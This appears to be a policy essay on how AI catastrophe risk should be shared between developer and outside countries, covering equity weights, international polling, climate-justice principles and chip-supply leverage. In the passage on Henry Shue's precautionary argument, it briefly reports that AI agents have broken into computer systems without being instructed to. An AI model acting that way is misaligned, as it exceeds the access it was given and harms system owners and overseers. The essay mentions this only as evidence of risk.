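Economists who dislike equity weights often point out that they can justify waste. With a weight of 10, a planner would take $1 million from Californians to deliver $150,000 to people in Niger, even if the other $850,000 were lost. Sending cash would help the poor far more cheaply, so on this view governments should maximise total income and then redistribute it. The 1995 IPCC summary accepts separating these two steps only if institutions for redistributing the costs exist or can be created. Such institutions barely exist between countries, and the fate of the windfall clause suggests that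 AI companies are unlikely to create them soon.

Consistency is a more awkward problem. A government that applied the same weights to its whole budget would spend most of it abroad, which no government does, so using them only for AI looks arbitrary. A defender can point to the difference between helping foreigners and endangering them. That difference is a good reason to count foreigners' losses in full, but a weaker reason to count a dollar of their gains eight times.

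Measurement can't settle the right value of h, either. Britain uses 1.3 to compare households but 1.0 to compare years, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, although both numbers describe how fast extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) raises modelling and data problems with the American version. In the AI example with a tenth of the gain going abroad, raising h from 1 to 1.4 increases the developer's limit from 12.9 to 17.9 times the planner's.

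Someone who finds all this too fragile could give every death the same dollar value and leave all other dollar amounts unadjusted. As in 1995, the result then depends on which value is chosen. The planner's limit in the example stays at 10% if every death is valued at the world average, but drops to 1.5% at the rich-country value, however widely the gains spread. This is because a death in Niger is now valued like one in California, while a pay rise in Niger is still counted at its actual dollar amount. A planner using the rich-country value would therefore reject growth that poor people might gladly take a risk for.

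We can also compare numbers of lives without giving them a monetary value. A one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, as many as malaria causes in 13 years. Suppose a two-year pause in AI development delayed the end of malaria by two years, leading to 1.2 million more deaths. The pause would still save lives on balance if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.015 percentage points. If the pause instead delayed AI that could prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, it would have to cut the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points.

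This comparison doesn't require choosing an exponent or a reference income, and it gives a child in Niger the same weight as an adult in California. But it counts only deaths, so it ignores the benefit to a family that AI would have lifted out of poverty, unless poverty would have killed them.

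## What people in different countries say about AI's risks and benefits

The risk limits in the earlier examples come from formulas, and nobody in Niger or Norway has agreed to them. It would be better to ask people how much risk they would accept. Since the start of 2025, pollsters have surveyed people in dozens of countries about AI, but they have mostly asked how AI in daily life makes people feel and have seldom asked about catastrophe.

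*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the survey with the most representative samples. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans that June. It did not survey China. Interviewers telephoned people in most of the rich countries and spoke to them face to face in the poorer ones. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned, more excited, or equally concerned and excited. A median of 34% across the countries were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally.

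The French polling company Ipsos (2026) did include China in its *AI Monitor*, an online survey of 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries, run from 20 March to 3 April 2026. In answer to separate questions, an average of 50% agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous", and 51% agreed that such products made them excited. In the table, the 2025 figures come from Pew and the 2026 figures from Ipsos.

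| Country | More concerned than excited, 2025 | More excited than concerned, 2025 | Nervous, 2026 | Excited, 2026 | AI will improve the country's economy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 10% | 64% | 33% | 24% |
| China | – | – | 40% | 83% | 77% |
| Canada | 45% | 9% | 67% | 26% | 14% |
| Germany | 29% | 17% | 41% | 37% | 21% |
| Japan | 28% | 16% | 31% | 47% | 24% |
| South Korea | 16% | 22% | 40% | 74% | 39% |
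| Brazil | 48% | 10% | 41% | 52% | 34% |
| South Africa | 30% | 18% | 53% | 68% | 45% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 14% | 43% | 76% | 38% |
| India | 19% | 16% | 63% | 79% | 65% |
| Kenya | 31% | 17% | – | – | – |
| Nigeria | 24% | 20% | – | – | – |

### The American and Chinese publics

People in the United States and China, the two countries that develop frontier AI, hold nearly opposite views of it. Half of Americans were mainly concerned about AI in 2025, as many as in any other country Pew surveyed, and in 2026 only Britons and Canadians were less excited about it than Americans. The Chinese were the most excited and the most confident that AI would help their economy, and South Koreans were almost as excited. Living in a country that builds frontier AI therefore doesn't by itself make people hopeful about it.

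Young people differ in the same way. For *Global Divide in AI Sentiment*, GlobeScan surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 markets in July and August 2025, asking them to rate how serious a global problem "the dangers of artificial intelligence" were. Among Gen Z, roughly those born since 1997, 40% of Americans chose "very serious", compared with 13% of Chinese.

In the earlier examples, the developer country accepted a high risk, outside countries would accept only a low one, and each government wanted what its residents wanted. That last assumption may not be true of the United States. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten Americans also wanted AI kept under human control. The American government may therefore be allowing more risk than either Americans or foreigners want.

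### Whether people in poorer countries are more hopeful

Most online surveys suggest that people in emerging economies view AI more favorably than people in advanced ones. Public First, a London research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a report published in 2026. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, Nigerians were the most likely to think AI would make society better, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. People in the United States and Canada were the most pessimistic. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Stanford HAI notes that the differences between countries in that survey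 remain after adjusting for age and education.

The Pew figures hardly show this gap. On average, 16% of people were mainly excited in both the 16 rich countries and the nine middle-income ones. Concern was slightly higher in the rich countries, at 36% against 32%, but this is partly because more people in the middle-income countries gave no answer, including about a quarter in India and a fifth in Nigeria. Among those who answered, the averages were 37% in the rich countries and 35% in the middle-income ones.

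Pew and Ipsos may have got different results because online surveys in poorer countries mostly reach city dwellers with good jobs and fast connections, who have the most to gain from AI. Another possible reason is that Pew asked people to weigh excitement against concern, while Ipsos let them agree to both, as many Indians must have done.

When GlobeScan asked about AI's dangers, the share of Gen Z who called them "very serious" was as high in India as in the United States, and nearly as high in Indonesia and South Africa, at 39%. It was 18% in France and 12% in Japan. A young Indian who expects AI to bring a better job may still think it dangerous, so the optimism in the other surveys doesn't prove that people in poorer countries are unconcerned about safety.

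The World Risk Poll covered many more poor countries, but its 2019 round came three years before ChatGPT. Gallup interviewed about 150,000 people in 142 countries, by telephone or face to face, and asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020) reports that 49% of people in Latin America and the Caribbean expected mostly harm, about the same as in North America (47%), but only 11% did in East Asia. Region seems to have mattered at least as much as income. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in a later Gallup poll, more people felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries.

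### Jobs, catastrophe and acceptable risk

People who dislike AI may be worried about losing jobs rather than about the collapse of civilisation. Ipsos found that 55% of Americans expected AI to make the job market worse over the next three to five years, compared with 25% of Chinese. But it also found that 52% of Chinese thought AI was likely to replace their own jobs within five years, about twice the American share. Chinese optimism therefore doesn't come from feeling safe at work, but it may come from four decades of growth in which people lost old jobs and found better ones.

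Detailed polling on catastrophe comes mostly from rich countries, especially the United States. In the *Politico* poll of September 2026, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency, reports that 17% thought this was almost certain and only 7% saw no risk. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others.

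There is much less data on other countries. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a 2025 review by a British research centre, draws mainly on North American and European surveys and warns against generalising from them. GZERO Media reports that many people in the 15 countries Public First surveyed said AI "taking control" was a major source of anxiety. That suggests the fear isn't limited to Americans, but it doesn't show how likely people in Nigeria or Vietnam think AI is to take control.

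People can also believe AI is risky and still accept the risk. In the *Politico* poll, 43% would let the United States fall behind other countries if safety required it, while 37% would take the risk in order to lead. Asked about pausing work on more advanced systems, 48% were in favour and 31% wanted development to continue because of its benefits. About 63% saw at least a moderate risk of extinction, so at least 15% saw such a risk and still didn't support a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

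These answers come closest to a risk limit, but none of them includes a number. One person's "moderate" risk might be 1% and another's 30%. Neither Pew nor Ipsos asked people to weigh a specific probability of catastrophe against a specific benefit. A pollster could ask, for example, whether companies should go ahead if AI had a 2% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise cure most cancers within ten years, then vary the probability and benefit between respondents to see where support turned into opposition.

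The answers would need careful interpretation, because people are bad at adjusting to the size of a number. In an experiment from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people react the same way to a 2% and a 0.2% chance of extinction, a government couldn't use their answers to set a risk limit, but it could still learn whether they thought any such gamble acceptable.

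### An experiment on regulation in seven countries

Asking people to choose between policies gives better evidence than asking about their feelings. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a *conjoint experiment* conducted online in December 2025 with 14,239 participants in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two options whose features vary randomly, so researchers can measure how much each feature affects the choice.

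Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in three ways:

- They aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

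A proposal aimed at safety was about 12 percentage points more likely to win than one aimed at innovation, roughly four times the effect of either of the other features. This difference is a little smaller than people's actual preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. When the aims differed, people chose safety about three times in five.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and weaker in Brazil and South Africa. In India and China it was small enough that chance could explain it. The countries that develop AI were therefore again at both ends of the range. Yet Chinese participants agreed more strongly than any other nationality that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, while Indians agreed least, at 4.8.

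People in all five outside countries preferred international regulation of AI, while in the two developer countries, the Chinese preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. This would make sense if people want decisions made where they have some influence, since a Brazilian law can't do much about a model trained in California. Seven countries are too few to be sure of the pattern.

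Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The better-off group's preference for safety was about 8.5 percentage points weaker. If the same is true of ministers and diplomats, their requests for more AI in UN speeches may reflect their own views better than those of the people they represent.

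Participants had to choose between safety and innovation but never had to say how much innovation they would give up. "Safety" is also an attractive word, although Lundgren and Tallberg tried to balance it by describing AI's benefits and risks before each set of choices. The experiment covered harms like surveillance and lost jobs, and someone who wants strict rules for police cameras may have no opinion about a pause in frontier development.

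### Why the answers can mislead

Ipsos warns that its samples in 15 countries, including China, India, Brazil and South Africa, are more urban, educated or affluent than the population and represent its more "connected" part. Lundgren and Tallberg also had too few Indian participants with little education. These made up only 5% of the Indian sample, so some of their answers received up to 17 times the average weight. More than half of the Indian participants, and 39% of all participants, failed a question checking whether they were reading carefully. The main results hardly changed when Lundgren and Tallberg excluded everyone who failed, and the preference for safety was similar or slightly stronger without the weights.

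Interviewing people face to face solves the sampling problem but reaches many who have never heard of AI. Poushter and colleagues found that people in richer countries were much more likely to have heard a lot about AI (the correlation with GDP per head was 0.81). The share who had was 47% in the United States, 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Only 46% of Indians had heard even a little, yet 89% trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. At least four in ten Indians therefore trusted their country to regulate something they did not report having heard of, which probably reflects their view of the government and not of AI.

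Some survey participants agree with whatever statement they see. In Ipsos's survey, 63% of Indian participants agreed that they trust AI tools and so don't check their work, and 67% agreed that they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway. The two statements nearly contradict each other, yet at least 30% agreed with both. So did at least 31% of Chinese participants. In the United States the two figures add up to only 72%, so possibly nobody agreed with both. Agreeing with everything inflates Ipsos's separate figures for both "nervous" and "excited" in some countries, which makes them hard to compare between countries.

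Wording and translation can also affect survey results. In the spring of 2025, 44% of Americans told Pew that they trusted their country to regulate AI "effectively", but only 31% told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate it "responsibly", according to Stanford HAI. If a changed word and different answer options can move a result by 13 points within one language, translating a word like "excited" into 20 languages could easily move it as much. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that Chinese participants scored every proposal higher than other nationalities did. Forced choices avoid that problem, which is a good reason to give their experiment more weight than the agreement scales.

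In China, people may hesitate to criticise a technology that the Communist Party treats as a national priority, and they see mostly favourable coverage of it. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier Chinese study in which people who used the media more saw more benefits in AI but no fewer risks. Ipsos's report also leaves China out of its results on two sensitive uses of AI, political advertising and national defence. But self-censorship can't fully explain Chinese participants' positive answers, because half of them said AI will probably take their job, which people afraid to sound negative would be unlikely to tell a pollster.

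The surveys also miss many of the countries that matter most to the moral argument. Pew, Ipsos, Public First, and Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed no low-income countries, so politicians or philosophers who say what people in Niger would want from AI are guessing.

### Whether outside publics want less risk than developers take

People outside the countries developing AI vary in their views of it, and they are not generally more cautious than people inside those countries. Canadians and Australians are about as worried as Americans, while South Koreans are much less worried. Nigerians and Indians are more hopeful in most surveys, which may be reasonable if they have more to gain from growth. In the seven-country experiment, Indians also cared less than Americans about putting safety first.

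In five of the seven countries, all except China and India, people clearly preferred regulation that puts safety ahead of innovation. The American government's policy is instead to win the AI race and let companies police themselves. That policy probably conflicts with what most Britons, Germans, Brazilians and South Africans want, and with what most Americans want too. But these preferences don't show how much risk people would accept, since someone who puts safety first might still accept a 0.01% chance of catastrophe or a 5% one.

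Across the countries Pew surveyed, a median of 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. A median of 48% distrusted the United States and 60% distrusted China, while 55% trusted their own country. Indonesians and South Africans, however, were more likely to trust China than the United States. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that most of the people who distrusted American models in Public First's poll were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway.

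Someone who doesn't trust Washington or Beijing to regulate AI has a reason to want a say in how they do it, whatever level of risk that person would accept. So existing polls support giving other countries a say more than they support any particular limit on risk. A government that wants to tell the developer countries how much risk its people accept will have to survey its people, with questions that state both the probability of harm and the benefit. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey needed only about 2,000 people in each country.

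## How well climate justice fits AI risk

In 2009 a group of small island states told the world's large emitters that they could not accept warming of 1.5°C or more. Six years later nearly every government adopted a treaty that included the 1.5°C figure. The islands had contributed almost nothing to climate change and could not stop it by themselves. Countries that don't develop AI are in roughly the same position with AI risk. Philosophers and diplomats have argued for more than 30 years about what emitters owe countries like these islands, and some of their answers also apply to countries that develop AI.

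### Who caused climate change and who suffers from it

The United States has emitted about a quarter of all the carbon dioxide released from fossil fuels since 1750. The countries of today's European Union account for about 17%, China for 15%, and India and Africa for about 3% each.

Climate damage falls mostly on people other than the main emitters. Pakistan emits less than 1% of the world's greenhouse gases, according to the Prindle Institute (2022), an American ethics centre. In 2022, according to the climate finance tracker Climate Funds Update (2026), floods there affected 33 million people and displaced eight million. The IPCC found that between 2010 and 2020 the death rate from floods, droughts and storms was 15 times as high in highly vulnerable regions as in the least vulnerable ones.

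Researchers can roughly estimate the economic damage from one country's emissions. *National attribution of historical climate damages* (Callahan and Mankin, 2022) estimates that American emissions cost the world more than $1.8 trillion in lost income between 1990 and 2014, and that Chinese emissions cost about as much.

### Principles for dividing the cost

Under the *polluter pays* principle, each country pays in proportion to what it has emitted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* lists the usual objections. Many past emitters are dead, many didn't know that emitting did harm, and some poor people can't live decently without emitting. Defenders reply that states outlive their citizens, and that nobody could plausibly plead ignorance after about 1990, since when roughly half of all emissions so far have occurred. The objection about poverty is harder to answer.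 *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* quotes India's climate plan, which says that nations fulfilling their people's "right to grow" can't be made to feel guilty.

The *beneficiary pays* principle puts the cost on whoever gained from the emissions. A Briton born in 2000 didn't build the Victorian factories but still enjoys some of the wealth they created. In *Compensation Duties*, the philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo thinks the worst problem is tracing the money. An oil company's profits go to shareholders, who spend them in shops, whose owners spend them elsewhere, until nearly everyone has benefited a little. The principle can also discourage useful work. A firm that sells flood barriers profits from climate change, but its profits shouldn't be confiscated.

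Under the *ability to pay* principle, richer countries pay more whatever they did in the past. This avoids the problem of past polluters having died, but it treats a rich country that caused the damage the same as an equally rich one that didn't. Mintz-Woo adds that being able to pay for something doesn't by itself create a duty to pay for it, and that the same money might do more good against poverty or disease.

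Governments combined these ideas in the UN climate convention of 1992, under the phrase *common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities*. Every country has to act, but those that did more of the damage or have more money must do more. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 turned this into binding targets for a fixed list of industrialised countries. But China, which was not on the list, became the largest annual emitter within a decade, and the United States never ratified the protocol. In Paris in 2015, governments dropped the list and let each country set its own target.

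### How island states got a temperature goal and a fund

The Alliance of Small Island States formed in 1990 and now has 39 members. In 1991 Vanuatu proposed on its behalf that industrialised countries should pay into an insurance pool for losses from rising seas. Half of each country's contribution would depend on its income and half on its emissions, a formula Vanuatu adapted from a 1963 treaty on nuclear accidents. Other governments left the pool out of the 1992 UN climate convention.

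The alliance did better with the temperature goal. In Copenhagen in 2009, the large emitters would accept only 2°C and a promise to review it. By 2015 the islands had won over other developing countries, and the Marshall Islands had assembled a coalition that included the European Union and the United States. The Paris Agreement commits governments to keep warming well below 2°C and to "pursue efforts" towards 1.5°C. In return, the islands accepted a statement that the agreement's article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. Average warming from 2023 to 2025 still exceeded 1.5°C, though the agreement refers to a longer period.

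*Loss and damage* means harm from climate change that countries have failed to prevent or adapt to. Governments agreed to create a fund for it in November 2022, 31 years after Vanuatu's proposal, and adopted its rules a year later in Dubai. Developing countries had asked for a fund that could spend at least $100 billion a year. Richer countries refused to set any amount, kept all contributions voluntary and repeated that the fund did not involve "liability or compensation", according to Climate Funds Update. The fund therefore pays for some of what polluters would owe, but countries can contribute without admitting liability.

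Countries pledged about $640 million to the loss and damage fund in Dubai, $112 million in 2024 and $32 million in 2025. The United States, which accounts for a quarter of the emissions, pledged $17.5 million, about 2% of the total. China had pledged nothing by February 2026. According to Palmuu (2026), in *Loss & Damage Fund*, the fund had $474 million available in July, with another $128 million signed for but not paid and $197 million pledged but not yet signed for. Developing countries may already need around $400 billion a year, so all the pledges since 2023 would cover about 18 hours of that need.

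The fund has struggled to spend even this money. In July it had 176 requests worth $2.8 billion, but its board approved none of them and postponed the first decisions to a meeting on 15–18 December (Hong, *LOSS AND DAMAGE FUND BOARD MEETING REVEALS FRICTION OVER WORLD BANK ROLE*, 2026). In August a flood killed more than 1,400 people in Nepal and China. Two months later the board set aside $20 million for Nepal, whose government needs $4.7 billion to rebuild (ABC News, *UN climate fund promises just $20 million for Nepal flood recovery*, 2026). This was the fund's first funding decision, and the payment still needed final approval (CNA, *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid*, 2026).

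At the UN climate talks that ended on 22 November, developing countries failed to get a stronger statement of richer countries' duty to pay. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026), which describes the talks, comes from an advocacy group that sides with them, but the fund's accounts support the complaint.

### What the principles would require for AI

Suppose the world needed $10 billion a year for AI safety research, independent tests of models, incident monitoring, and better defences for hospitals and power grids in outside countries. The amount is invented, but figures from earlier sections show roughly how each principle would divide it.

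| Principle | Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polluter pays | AI computing capacity in May 2025 | $7.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Beneficiary pays | Gain from AI in the IMF's high case | $3.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Ability to pay | Share of world income | $2.6 billion | $1.7 billion | $5.7 billion |

The United States accounts for about a quarter of the world's past emissions and about a quarter of the world's income, so its climate bill is about the same under polluter pays and ability to pay. Its AI bill is nearly three times as large under polluter pays as under ability to pay. Climate negotiators could therefore agree that the United States should pay a lot without agreeing why, but AI negotiators would have to choose between the two principles. Norwegians, for example, might reasonably object to an ability-to-pay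 rule under which they help fund protection from a danger that Californian companies create.

The standard objections to the polluter-pays principle are much weaker for AI. The people who build frontier models are alive, and they know about the danger. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. No one needs to train a frontier model to escape poverty, though people may need what such models eventually produce. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who considered AI developers and those who govern them the most responsible for dealing with the risks.

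The beneficiary-pays principle fits AI risk less well. A Kenyan firm that saves money with a free model and Norway's sovereign wealth fund have both benefited from AI, but neither decides how carefully OpenAI tests its agents. The principle would also charge companies that sell protection against AI-assisted cyberattacks, which, like makers of flood barriers, profit from a danger they help reduce. It makes more sense for the windfall profits discussed earlier, which are easier to identify than small savings spread across the economy.

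The ability-to-pay principle is most useful if a disaster bankrupts the developer, because the victims would still need help and rich countries could afford to give it. It also supports paying for computer security in Niger, whether or not anyone there has suffered an attack.

### Proposals to copy climate institutions

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) applies common but differentiated responsibilities to AI. The conference is an international organisation based in China, and researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Cambridge led the work. Applying the principle requires a list of the countries with greater responsibilities. In climate negotiations China counts as a developing country and has no formal duty to provide finance. If AI negotiators copied that classification, the country with the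 second-largest AI industry would be a recipient. A list for AI should instead depend on who trains frontier models, and governments should revise it every year or two so that it doesn't become outdated as Kyoto's did.

Other proposals copy particular climate institutions. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) suggests a centre for AI skills and technology transfer modelled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network. Such a centre could help poorer countries monitor and use AI, but it would do little to change how companies in California and Hangzhou train it.

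*AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, an article in the Australian policy journal *Pearls and Irritations*, proposes regular Paris-style commitments, along with limits and verification like those in nuclear arms control. The limits and verification are necessary because a government that misses its own target under the Paris Agreement faces little more than criticism. The world can survive many missed emissions targets, but one secret training run might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

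### Harm that accumulates and harm that comes at once

Each ton of carbon dioxide adds a little to the damage, so if Germany emits less and China doesn't, the world still warms less than it would have. One country's restraint on AI may not reduce the risk if a rival goes ahead anyway. Payment is also different, because a country that pays others for its emissions is paying for damage that has partly happened already. A country developing AI would be paying for a catastrophe that may never happen, and its voters might see this as paying for nothing.

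Climate change also has visible victims. Researchers found that warming had weakened the mountainside whose collapse caused Nepal's flood, and Nepal's prime minister could describe the dead to the UN General Assembly a few weeks later. The only comparable evidence for AI comes from smaller incidents such as the Medicare breach. The polluter pays principle fits these incidents well, because an AI agent's operator can be made to pay for the damage the agent caused, but they don't show how much should be paid for the risk of extinction.

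### Counting tons and guessing probabilities

Governments can estimate a country's carbon emissions from the fuel it burns. They disagree about how much damage a ton does, and equity weights can multiply the damage estimate several times, but that disagreement affects the total bill and not how emitters should split it. For AI, both the total and the split are in dispute. A charge proportional to the risk of extinction would be about eight times as large under the AI specialists' 2022 forecast as under the superforecasters'.

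Computing capacity is easy to count but only loosely connected to the danger. A charge on chips would cost two companies the same if they used the same number, even if one tested its models carefully and the other did no testing. The charge would give companies a reason to train less, but not to train more safely. A discount for models that pass independent tests would partly fix this, if the tests were good enough to detect the danger.

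Probabilities matter for the climate too. To have a 66% chance of staying below 1.5°C, the world could emit only half as much as it could for a 33% chance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. But climate scientists agree on how emissions cause warming. The philosopher Henry Shue argues that precise probabilities are unnecessary when three conditions hold: the possible loss is massive, people understand how it would happen and can see that the conditions for it are building up, and prevention doesn't cost too much.

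AI clearly meets Shue's condition about loss. It partly meets his condition about the mechanism, since AI agents have already broken into systems without being instructed to, but researchers still dispute whether such failures could grow into a permanent loss of control. Whether prevention requires too much sacrifice depends on the policy. Monitoring and testing would cost little compared with AI investment, while a ten-year pause might delay treatments that would save millions of lives. Shue's argument therefore supports paying for safety more clearly than it supports stopping development.

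Stephen Gardiner's stricter version of the precautionary principle applies only where people care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum. A Norwegian may feel that way about the gains from AI, but a family in Niger probably doesn't.

### Few developers and little time

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to scientific consensus, available substitutes and economic arrangements that made the treaty attractive to poorer countries. Scientists have no such consensus on AI risk, but existing models are a partial substitute for more dangerous ones, and money could deal with some of the economic objections.

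*The AI Risk Spectrum* also argues that AI is harder to govern than the climate because it moves faster and involves more diverse actors. This seems right about AI in general but wrong about the frontier, where a few companies in two countries would have to change what they do. By contrast, nearly everyone burns fossil fuels or buys things from people who do. Even large carbon producers outnumber frontier AI developers. Richard Heede's *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions* (2014) traced 63% of industrial emissions of both gases up to 2010 to 90 companies and state producers.

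Restraint on frontier AI would also leave most people's lives as they are, whereas cutting emissions means replacing cars, boilers and power stations. And the developer countries may disagree less about catastrophe than about other matters. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) says that the major powers are beginning to agree about the worst dangers. But having only two main developers also means that either can wreck an agreement by itself. A climate treaty can still achieve most of its aims if Canada leaves, but an AI treaty may achieve almost nothing if either China or the United States does. Outsiders could try to penalise leaving, as the members of a "climate club" would do with tariffs.

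Time is a more serious difference. It took the islands 25 years to get from forming their alliance to the Paris Agreement. Over the next decade, they gained a fund that has barely started and the International Court of Justice's climate opinion. If AI leaders are right that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years, outside countries don't have time to repeat that process.

### Which principles carry over

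Compensation after the event is the part of climate justice that fits AI risk worst. Nepal's $20 million is a tiny part of its loss, but Nepalis are alive to receive it. A loss and damage fund for AI would help only after disasters that people and governments survive. For the worst cases, the countries developing AI would have to pay beforehand, and the money should go to reducing the danger.

The polluter-pays principle fits AI best if the payment depends on risk instead of past harm. Mintz-Woo proposes a climate version called "polluter pays, then receives". On this view, emitting isn't wrong in itself, but emitters have to pay for the harm they do to others and may claim payment for any benefit. The earlier invented example shows how this could work for AI. In it, the world gains 100 units or loses 900, and the developer country gets 40% of the gain and suffers 5% of the loss.

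| Probability of catastrophe | Developer's expected gain before payment | Expected effect on other countries | Developer's expected gain after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | +14 | 50 |
| 8% | 33 | −13 | 20 |
| 10% | 31.5 | −31.5 | 0 |
| 20% | 23 | −123 | −100 |

If the probability of catastrophe is 8%, the developer pays the other countries 13 units and still goes ahead. Above 10%, it does better by stopping, which is also when a global planner would stop. A selfish government would therefore make the choice that is best for everyone, as long as it had to pay in advance and everyone agreed on the probability.

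Neither condition holds today. The last part of the principle is also hard to accept, because at 5%, outside countries would owe the developer 14 units for a gamble they never agreed to. It seems fairer for benefits abroad to reduce what the developer owes, but never to the point where outside countries owe the developer.

The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities also applies to AI, though different countries would have the larger duties. Developer countries would report incidents quickly and pay for most of the testing and monitoring. Other countries would still have duties, such as securing their computer systems and refusing to host training runs that break the rules, and poorer ones would get help with the cost. Once developer countries have paid for the danger they create, ability to pay is the fairest way to decide who provides that help.

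Outside countries should also seek a fixed charge on frontier computing capacity instead of voluntary pledges like those the islands got. The islands' loss and damage fund sets no amount that donors must give, and new pledges fell by about 95% in two years. A fixed charge would be harder to win, but a government that had agreed to one could not quietly drop it. Five American companies may invest $700 billion in 2026, and 1% of that would be $7 billion, more than eight times what the whole world has pledged for loss and damage.

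## What outside countries can do to change developers' conduct

The United States or China would have to agree to a charge on frontier computing, and neither has much reason to unless outside countries can offer or withhold something its AI companies need. Some countries can, because American companies depend on Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips, sell subscriptions in Germany and are building data centres in Abu Dhabi. The table compares the main kinds of leverage.

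| Leverage | Main holders | How fast it would bite | Cost to the holder | Likely retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines and materials | Netherlands, Japan | Years for new machines, months for servicing and chemicals | Lost sales, and customers who look for other suppliers | A ban on American parts, tariffs |
| Advanced chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Months | A large part of national exports | Tariffs, weaker military protection |
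| Access to markets | EU, other large markets | Days for a ban, years for a new law | Loss of useful services | Tariffs, visa bans |
| Sites, electricity and capital | Gulf states | Hours for a power cut, years for refusing new sites | Lost investment | Refusal of chip export licences |
| Minerals | Congo, South Africa | Months, once stockpiles run down | Export income | New mines elsewhere, less security help |
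| Diplomacy | Any government | Usually years | Very little | Usually none |

### Chips and the machines that make them

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the fast memory that goes with them, and Japanese companies supply much of the silicon and many of the chemicals. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments could track and control new AI chips fairly easily because so few factories are involved.

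The Dutch are in a dispute with Washington over this position. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make allies tighten their export controls on China or face American restrictions on their chipmaking equipment. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, says the bill is expected to cover the sale and servicing of ASML's older "immersion" machines. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". According to *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (Xinhua, 2026), he would try to stop the law from taking effect even if Congress passed it. The government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU.

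In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, warning that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). The Dutch still cooperate with Washington, however. Sjoerdsma signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in the same week in June that the Dutch were lobbying against the bill (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026).

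The Dutch are trying to keep selling machines to China, not to make AI safer. China has bought about a third of ASML's output in recent years. Sjoerdsma says the bill covers technology that can't make AI chips. That is true of some machines, but Chinese companies have used ASML's better immersion machines to make AI chips. A Dutch victory could therefore help China, which is in second place, catch up.

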